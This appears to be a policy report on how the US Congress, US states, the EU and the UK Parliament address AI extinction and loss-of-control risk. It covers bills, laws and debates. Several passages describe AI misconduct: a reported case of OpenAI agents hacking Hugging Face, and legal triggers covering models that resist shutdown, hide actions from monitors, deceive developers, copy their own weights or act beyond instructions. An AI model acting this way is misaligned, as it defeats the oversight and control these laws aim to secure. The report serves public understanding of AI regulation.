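Elected politicians' public statements could overstate or understate their private concern. Some may sign a statement on extinction because a campaigner asked and they see no political risk in it. Others may worry in private but fear sounding foolish, or hesitate to contradict a party leader, as Republicans would if they took seriously what Trump has called a "hoax". Comparing the same legislators' anonymous answers with their public statements would show which is more common.

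Confidentiality does not remove all of the pressure either. Sixteen of the Institute's 111 respondents answered in an interview, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge may have encouraged more socially acceptable answers. The survey was about the dangers of AI and was run by people who study them, so the acceptable answer was probably to express concern.

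## How has the United States Congress treated the risk?

Members of Congress have heard testimony about human extinction from AI since 2023, and several have introduced bills to address loss of control over AI. But by early December 2026, Congress had passed no safety rules for frontier models. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often members mention extinction or loss of control. The next best evidence is their hearings, bills and remarks to reporters, which over-represent members with a strong interest in AI.

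### Hearings and bills before 2026

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, reminded Sam Altman that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Altman said that the technology could go "quite wrong" only after the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, also a witness, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman also proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models.

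In July, Blumenthal's subcommittee heard Dario Amodei warn that AI could soon help people make biological weapons, while Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, discussed the risk of losing control of AI. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI for senators, one of them partly about "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a roadmap that left most of the law-making to the Senate's committees. Its most concrete proposal was to raise federal spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year.

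Senators' bills have focused on different dangers. In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill to create an office that would review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber threats, which are mostly forms of misuse. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

In September 2025, Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which covers loss of control as well as misuse. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would pass three of the four tests given at the start for a government body, because its mandate explicitly includes the risk, it would do technical work, and it could compel companies. The bill has not become law.

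### The "kill switch" bill

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives.

According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to restrict or shut down their own models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The department could act if a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, hid its actions from monitoring systems, pursued a goal its developer never intended, or gained unauthorised access to its own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). It could also act if a model's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in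 economic damage.

Any order would have to be proportionate, so officials might first tell a company to reduce a model's computing power or disable one capability. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

These triggers closely match the idea of loss of control, and several would let the government step in before anyone dies. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face hack that prompted it, because the hack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A shutdown order would also achieve little against a model that had already copied itself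 to computers outside its developer's control.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that OpenAI's system had simply done what people directed it to do. That may be true of its goal, but nobody had told it to break into another company. Thierer also warned that a federal standard could become "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and then stop trying to exceed. This could happen with any minimum standard, and how much it matters depends on how hard companies would compete on safety without one.

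### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party on the same day as the kill switch bill. Obernolte studied AI at university before founding a video game company. A Los Angeles Times columnist called the bill the strongest regulation yet proposed at the federal level and thought Obernolte had the best chance of passing it (*This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI*, 2026).

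The duties in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) increase with a company's size:

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks. It would also have to tell a new under secretary of commerce about critical safety incidents, including loss of control.
- Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and undergo a yearly audit.
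- Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending would also have to hire a licensed private evaluator and give it access to their records at any time.

An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model, its release, or its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The power over internal use matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling access.

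The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone with a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime, or evading control. The MIT group mentioned at the start set its threshold at a million deaths. A low threshold makes sense in a law because officials want to act on a small disaster before a large one, and extinction would also exceed it. But the definition leaves out people's gradual loss of influence to AI.

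The evaluators' standard is less clear. They would judge whether a company has reduced the risk enough for a model's "anticipated benefits" to outweigh it, but the summary gives no numerical threshold. An evaluator who expects a model to cure cancer might accept a higher chance of disaster than others would. The national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed widely about how much risk is acceptable.

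The FRONTIER Act would also make the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu and Moran's bill would give Homeland Security a very similar power. Congress could not sensibly pass both bills as introduced; it would first have to decide which department is in charge.

### The reaction in September 2026

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that three days after Jacob Coxon publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, dozens of members had called for urgent action, most of them Democrats, with a handful of Republicans. The coverage gives no more exact count, and Congress has 535 voting members. The figure also doesn't show how many members believe in the risk of extinction, since a member could want quick action because of hacking alone.

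Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer, also gave a closed briefing in Congress that month. In a statement published by NDTV Profit in December, Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would lead to human extinction within a few decades.

Members who wanted urgent action disagreed on what to do. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. Lieu promoted his kill switch bill. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, called the issue "so straightforward" compared with the national debt, because even the industry wants regulation. But the dispute over state law suggests that AI companies and their trade groups will disagree about which rules to adopt, even if they all ask for some.

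Other members supported some action but wanted to take it slowly. Moran had co-written the kill switch bill, yet he responded to the warnings by writing that "we need AI to flourish" and asking for prudent policymaking. Prior (2026) reports in *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* that Ralph Norman, a South Carolina Republican, thought the subject too complex for Congress to act on before the end of the year. Jimmy Patronis of Florida said AI needs a kill switch but doubted that Congress has the expertise to direct a new technology.

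Some Republicans suspected the companies' motives. Troy Downing of Montana, a former research scientist, asked why executives who fear disaster do not stop their own work, and concluded that "there's something else going on there". The companies usually answer that a firm that stops alone will fall behind its rivals, which is why Amodei asked the leading companies to slow down together. This could be an honest reason to ask for government help, but giving it does not show that an executive is sincere.

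Brad Knott of North Carolina suspected that large companies want regulation to suppress smaller competitors. This has happened in other industries, and a rich company would find it easier than a smaller one to meet a requirement for federal approval. The objection is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, because its heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue.

A senior Democrat on a House committee shared some Republicans' scepticism, telling Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The member also thought Congress needed to understand AI better. Obernolte, however, urged his colleagues to act before a "Chernobyl moment". He thought Trump's "hoax" post was aimed at excessive regulation and did not rule out all oversight.

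The calls for action came when the House had four working days left before the election. Solender found no sign that Republican leaders considered the matter urgent. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres, and many Democrats were already talking about 2027. In the last week of the session, Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, promoted a bill on "rogue" AI agents. Gottheimer said it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for identifying every agent on a network, monitoring it and cutting off its access. Such standards could help a hospital or bank protect itself, but they would not restrict what AI companies build.

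### A ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, went much further on 23 September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system.

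These companies would also need a federal charter, and regulators could inspect their premises and AI systems and speak to their employees without restriction, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). The bill would ban what Casar calls "AI building AI", as well as models that try to escape human oversight or deceive people. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' announcement, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

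Of the main proposals, this one addresses existential risk most directly. It counts a system as superintelligence if the system could destroy or disempower humanity, or if its abilities exceed those of humans. Summaries differ on the second criterion. The sponsors' announcement refers to AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", while MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) cites a summary that includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so.

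The difference could determine what the permanent ban covers. Today's best models already match people at many written tasks, so a court might apply the broader wording to some of them. Casar promised that nobody would take away people's ChatGPT, which fits the narrower wording better.

In his December statement, Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". That argument is persuasive if a pause would do little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent. Opponents object that a pause would delay any medical advances that depend on stronger AI and would bind American companies while Chinese ones carried on. The bill makes it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop others from building superintelligence, but the pause would take effect whether or not those measures were in place.

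Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times gave the bill little chance of passing in a Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
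| Main sponsors | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |
| Grounds for stopping a model | Loss of control, 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Superintelligence, or any advanced AI until safety rules exist |
| Department in charge | Homeland Security | Commerce | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
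| Heaviest penalties | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day; criminal penalties if wilful | 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company |

### A select committee on AI

The bills are spread across several committees. The House sent the kill switch bill to the Homeland Security Committee, and the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action on that bill by early September. A bill by Obernolte to protect AI whistleblowers went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. By late November 2026, the committee had not held a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it forward.

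Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, therefore proposed a bipartisan select committee, a special panel on a single subject. Lieu had privately suggested the same to House Democratic leaders. Support for a select committee is poor evidence that a member fears extinction. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong also supported the idea, because the panel could study AI so that other committees' staff would not have to.

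The Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for a panel with members from both chambers in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. It regards the automation of AI research as a threat to the world that Congress needs to address quickly.

The main opposition to a select panel comes from members who would lose influence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, had not ruled one out as of October. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer has not stated his position.

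Even if Congress creates such a panel, the panel may only be able to investigate and make recommendations. The same competing committees would still handle the legislation unless the resolution creating the panel also lets it send bills to a vote.

### Should federal law override state law?

Some states have passed their own rules for frontier models, and members of Congress disagree about whether a federal law should replace them. A federal "ceiling" would stop states from setting stricter rules than Congress does, while a "floor" would let them.

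Supporters of a ceiling want companies to deal with one set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. Most of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI. Opponents fear that a ceiling would remove existing state rules and leave only what Congress could agree on.

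Congress has rejected attempts to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). The third was the 269-page draft of June 2026 from which Obernolte and Trahan developed the FRONTIER Act. The draft combined audits of large AI companies with a three-year ban on state laws about how developers build models. Unions and consumer groups rejected it, and Lieu and the other co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

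The FRONTIER Act narrowed the restriction. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan promoted this as "a single, clear national standard" for developers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But on 19 November, after the election, she released a summary of a revised bill that would let stricter state laws stand. She has not yet published the revised bill's text.

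Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that somebody would have to decide which state laws are stricter. For example, a state might require faster incident reports but cover fewer companies.

Trahan's change also removes much of what the bill offered the industry, because states could keep adding rules. It is unclear whether Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors will keep supporting it. But a bill that barred states from going beyond federal rules would now struggle to pass the House. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair in November, has said that he would reject such a bill and is drafting a testing and audit bill that sets a federal minimum states could add to.

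### The new majorities and the veto

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They give Republicans 173 House seats, which leaves three undecided. Wiblin gives the same Senate figure but a lower minimum of 250 House seats for Democrats, so the final House count could differ slightly.

The margins are large but not large enough to pass a law on their own. Senators need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills, so even if every Democrat agreed, they would need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks Democrats could probably find four for an AI bill, and names Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who already want action.

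If Trump vetoed the bill, its supporters would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override him. According to Lau and colleagues' figures, those votes would have to include at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Few Republicans have defied Trump on the issue. He opposes binding rules and prefers the voluntary accord he signed with six technology executives in September.

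The bills the president is most likely to sign may barely address extinction. In March, the White House asked Congress to protect children and intellectual property, keep electricity costs down, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could try to align their proposals with these requests. A deal on those terms could help many people but still leave frontier models without safety rules.

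According to the Associated Press, the leading safety proposals are federal standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reporting, transparency rules and a kill switch, but members have not agreed which to include in a final bill. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits for frontier developers, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public is more engaged and states are passing laws.

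Wiblin, who favours much stronger rules, suggests several ways around a veto. Congress could add funding for government testing of AI models to a defence or spending bill that Trump needs, and senators could block nominees whose views on AI they reject. Committees could also question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests. Such hearings cannot make a company delay a model, but they could uncover a great deal, and they are the surest option because the new majorities can hold them without the president's agreement.

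Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, which orders officials to assess threats to human civilisation but sets no rules for AI companies. In the final weeks of 2026, bills about the economic side of AI were moving faster than bills about loss of control. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting rules and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres. The law firm also thought Congress might restrict exports of AI chips before the end of the session.

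Lieu wanted the House to pass the kill switch bill in the same period, but by late November the Homeland Security Committee had not sent it to the floor. Any bill not enacted before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

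## What have other legislatures said and enacted?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier models, although Congress has not. State law now defines catastrophic risk. The European Union has binding rules on what it calls "systemic risk". Members of the British Parliament have debated superintelligence by name several times, but Britain had no law on frontier AI as of early December 2026.

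### Why California's first bill failed

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, as well as modified versions of them. The threshold for modified versions was 3 × 10²⁵ operations of further training, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

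Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by cost and size, which might give the public a false sense of security because a small specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions. But he accepted that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

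A year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which again selects models by the computing power used to train them, so his first objection can't have been decisive. The bigger change is that SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish their plans and report incidents, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended whistleblower protections and transparency about how companies develop models, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to write those recommendations into law. The bill also became milder as it moved through the legislature. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not.

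### The definition of catastrophic risk

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The earlier draft set the threshold for deaths and injuries at 100 people.

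The harm must come from a single incident involving certain conduct by the model, as in the FRONTIER Act's very similar definition. The California State Assembly's analysis of the final bill lists three kinds of conduct: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft; and evading the control of the developer or user.

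Some summaries misstate how California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists evading control as a catastrophic risk by itself, but under the statute it counts only if it could also cause harm above the threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* refers to more than fifty deaths, but serious injuries also count, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

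New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses California's definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature passed the original version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes, which she signed in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the changes replaced the state's own term, "critical harm", and removed a ban on deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of such harm. California's vetoed SB 1047 had contained the same kind of ban.

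Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says legislators modelled it substantially on the other two laws. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three very similar in scope and substance, except that only Illinois requires independent audits.

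| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

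### What companies have to do

California places its heaviest duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimates that about five to eight companies qualify, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each must publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must also publish transparency reports, share their risk assessments and report critical safety incidents to the state (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

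According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York requires the same plans and transparency reports as California and creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to enforce the requirements. Companies must normally report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

In New York, loss of control of a frontier model counts as such an incident if it causes death or bodily injury, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer might therefore have nothing to report if an agent escaped but hurt nobody. IRMI also reports that large developers must send the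 office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

The audits are the most important addition in Illinois. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to check whether they comply (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). In the other two states, a company could publish an excellent plan and ignore it until an employee reported it or an accident revealed it. But companies still write their own plans, so an auditor can find that a company has followed its plan even if the plan is weak.

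### Fifty casualties and human extinction

Human extinction, at about eight billion deaths, would far exceed the threshold of 50 and meet the states' definition, but the laws have no separate category for it. A company has the same basic duties whether it expects that its model might help someone injure 60 people or that it might kill everyone.

As in the FRONTIER Act, the low threshold lets officials act on a small disaster before a large one occurs. The listed conduct also includes early steps in several extinction scenarios, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading control.

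The drawback is that a company can comply while spending most of its effort on smaller, more likely disasters. The definition also sets no minimum probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Most of the national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, and a company that agreed with them might argue that such a small risk is not material. A regulator could reply that even a 0.5% chance of everyone dying is enormous.

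The laws barely cover a gradual loss of influence to AI, which involves no single incident. A model that seized control without hurting anyone could also fall outside the definition, at least until it caused damage.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, warned in a 2016 draft report on robotics that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and challenge people's ability to control it and to ensure the survival of the species. The resolution Parliament adopted in 2017 kept the statement that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term but dropped the warning about survival.

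The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk from these models' most advanced capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale. The Act does not mention extinction.

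The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, and a company can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the Act's threshold. The Act does not specify a number of deaths or an amount of damage.

The definition is broader than California's because it includes harm to fundamental rights and does not require a single incident. A gradual loss of human influence could qualify as harm to "society as a whole" much more easily than it could meet a casualty threshold. But the broader definition also lets a company comply by working on many risks that have nothing to do with human survival.

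The Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law without creating duties, come closer to discussing existential risk. Recital 110 mentions problems of control when a model does not follow human intentions, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The largest disaster it describes is a chain reaction that affects a whole city, field of activity or community, which is far short of extinction.

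Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act leaves the details to a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter must always assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having its goals changed, and power-seeking among the possible sources.

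For each risk, a signatory must work out how the harm could happen, test the model for the relevant capabilities and tendencies, and decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. If the risk exceeds that level, the company must reduce it before going ahead, or restrict or withdraw the model. The code also requires a report within five days if a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which it copies its own weights to another computer. Unlike New York's rule on loss of control, this requirement applies even if no one is hurt.

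The EU has the clearest official rules on loss of control, but companies still set their own limits for acceptable risk. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

### Warnings in the British Parliament

Members of the House of Lords, the UK Parliament's unelected chamber, raised superintelligence repeatedly in early 2026. On 8 January Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, called it "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about future autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight and control.

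Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, quoted the same warning later that month. He also quoted a warning from the government's AI Security Institute that in the worst case there could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). On 29 January he opened a debate on an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked the advocacy group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament).

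ControlAI was also behind the most ambitious bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in Britain. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted the bill, and that bills from individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) links such bills in Britain and the United States to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

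Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers from several parties asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They also wanted Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek an international agreement.

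The signatories make up about 5% of the two Houses. Sobel says that over 125 parliamentarians, about 9%, have backed ControlAI's milder call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. The debates, like the signatures, do not show what most members think, because most of the peers who speak in them chose to attend out of interest. But they do show that the subject is respectable enough to raise in Parliament.

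MPs discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber (Westminster Brief's *AI Safety*). On 19 November 2026, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru led the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the main Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reports that he wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Before the debate, Lake mentioned a former Anthropic engineer who had warned of an existential threat within the decade.

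### Two committees with different priorities

Two parliamentary committees called for stronger rules that autumn, for different reasons. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, recommended a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Its inquiry had asked what regulation might be necessary to protect human rights as people develop and use AI (UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*). That question covers surveillance and discrimination as well as threats to life, so the recommendation is not evidence that the committee expects AI to cause human extinction.

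One witness complained to the inquiry that the government's promised AI bill would probably be too narrow to deal with systems such as ChatGPT. The government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", according to a transcript from UK Parliament. For someone who mainly fears loss of control, future models are the right ones to regulate. A single bill could cover both current and future models, but it would take longer to write and give more people a reason to oppose it.

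The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came closer to addressing the concerns about control in its report *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It warned that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and identified ten gaps in British rules. For example, officials have no statutory power to demand access to a model, and companies have no general duty to report incidents. The report also discusses controls on training and internal use, and a "power to stop". Together these would give the government powers to compel companies, which voluntary testing does not, but a select committee can only recommend them.

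### The British government's position

Before it won the 2024 election, the UK Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. Since then, ministers have acknowledged the risk more and more openly but have not introduced a bill to create those rules.

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, now the minister for AI, said in a written answer that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously". A month later Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in the Lords, was more cautious, saying people still disagreed about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can build it (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). In February Lord Leong told peers that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament). All three mentioned uncertainty or debate among experts, and the two peers pointed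 to the work of the AI Security Institute.

When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government mentioned a "regulation for growth Bill", meant to help Britain benefit from AI (Westminster Brief). In September it rejected Sobel's bill as the wrong approach. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government wanted to lead the world on AI regulation but struggled to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

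Narayan told MPs on 12 October that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. In his written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), he said the government must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions". He announced stronger cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to such incidents. These measures could limit the damage from an escaped agent, but they would not stop a company from building a dangerous one.

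Burnham went further on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute said AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but stressed that this was highly uncertain. He said the world was at a tipping point and that humans must remain in control.

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attributes to the letter the claim that AI which improves itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, shows that these were Burnham's own words. He had just read out a passage from the Institute that called the prospect highly uncertain. Neither passage he read out mentions extinction.

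Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham hopes that G20 leaders will sign the compact in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The article contrasts his position with Trump's rejection of international guardrails. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

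But he did not announce a frontier AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) mentions only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services and data centres and make them report serious attacks within 24 hours. AI companies are only "asked" to be transparent and to work with the Institute.

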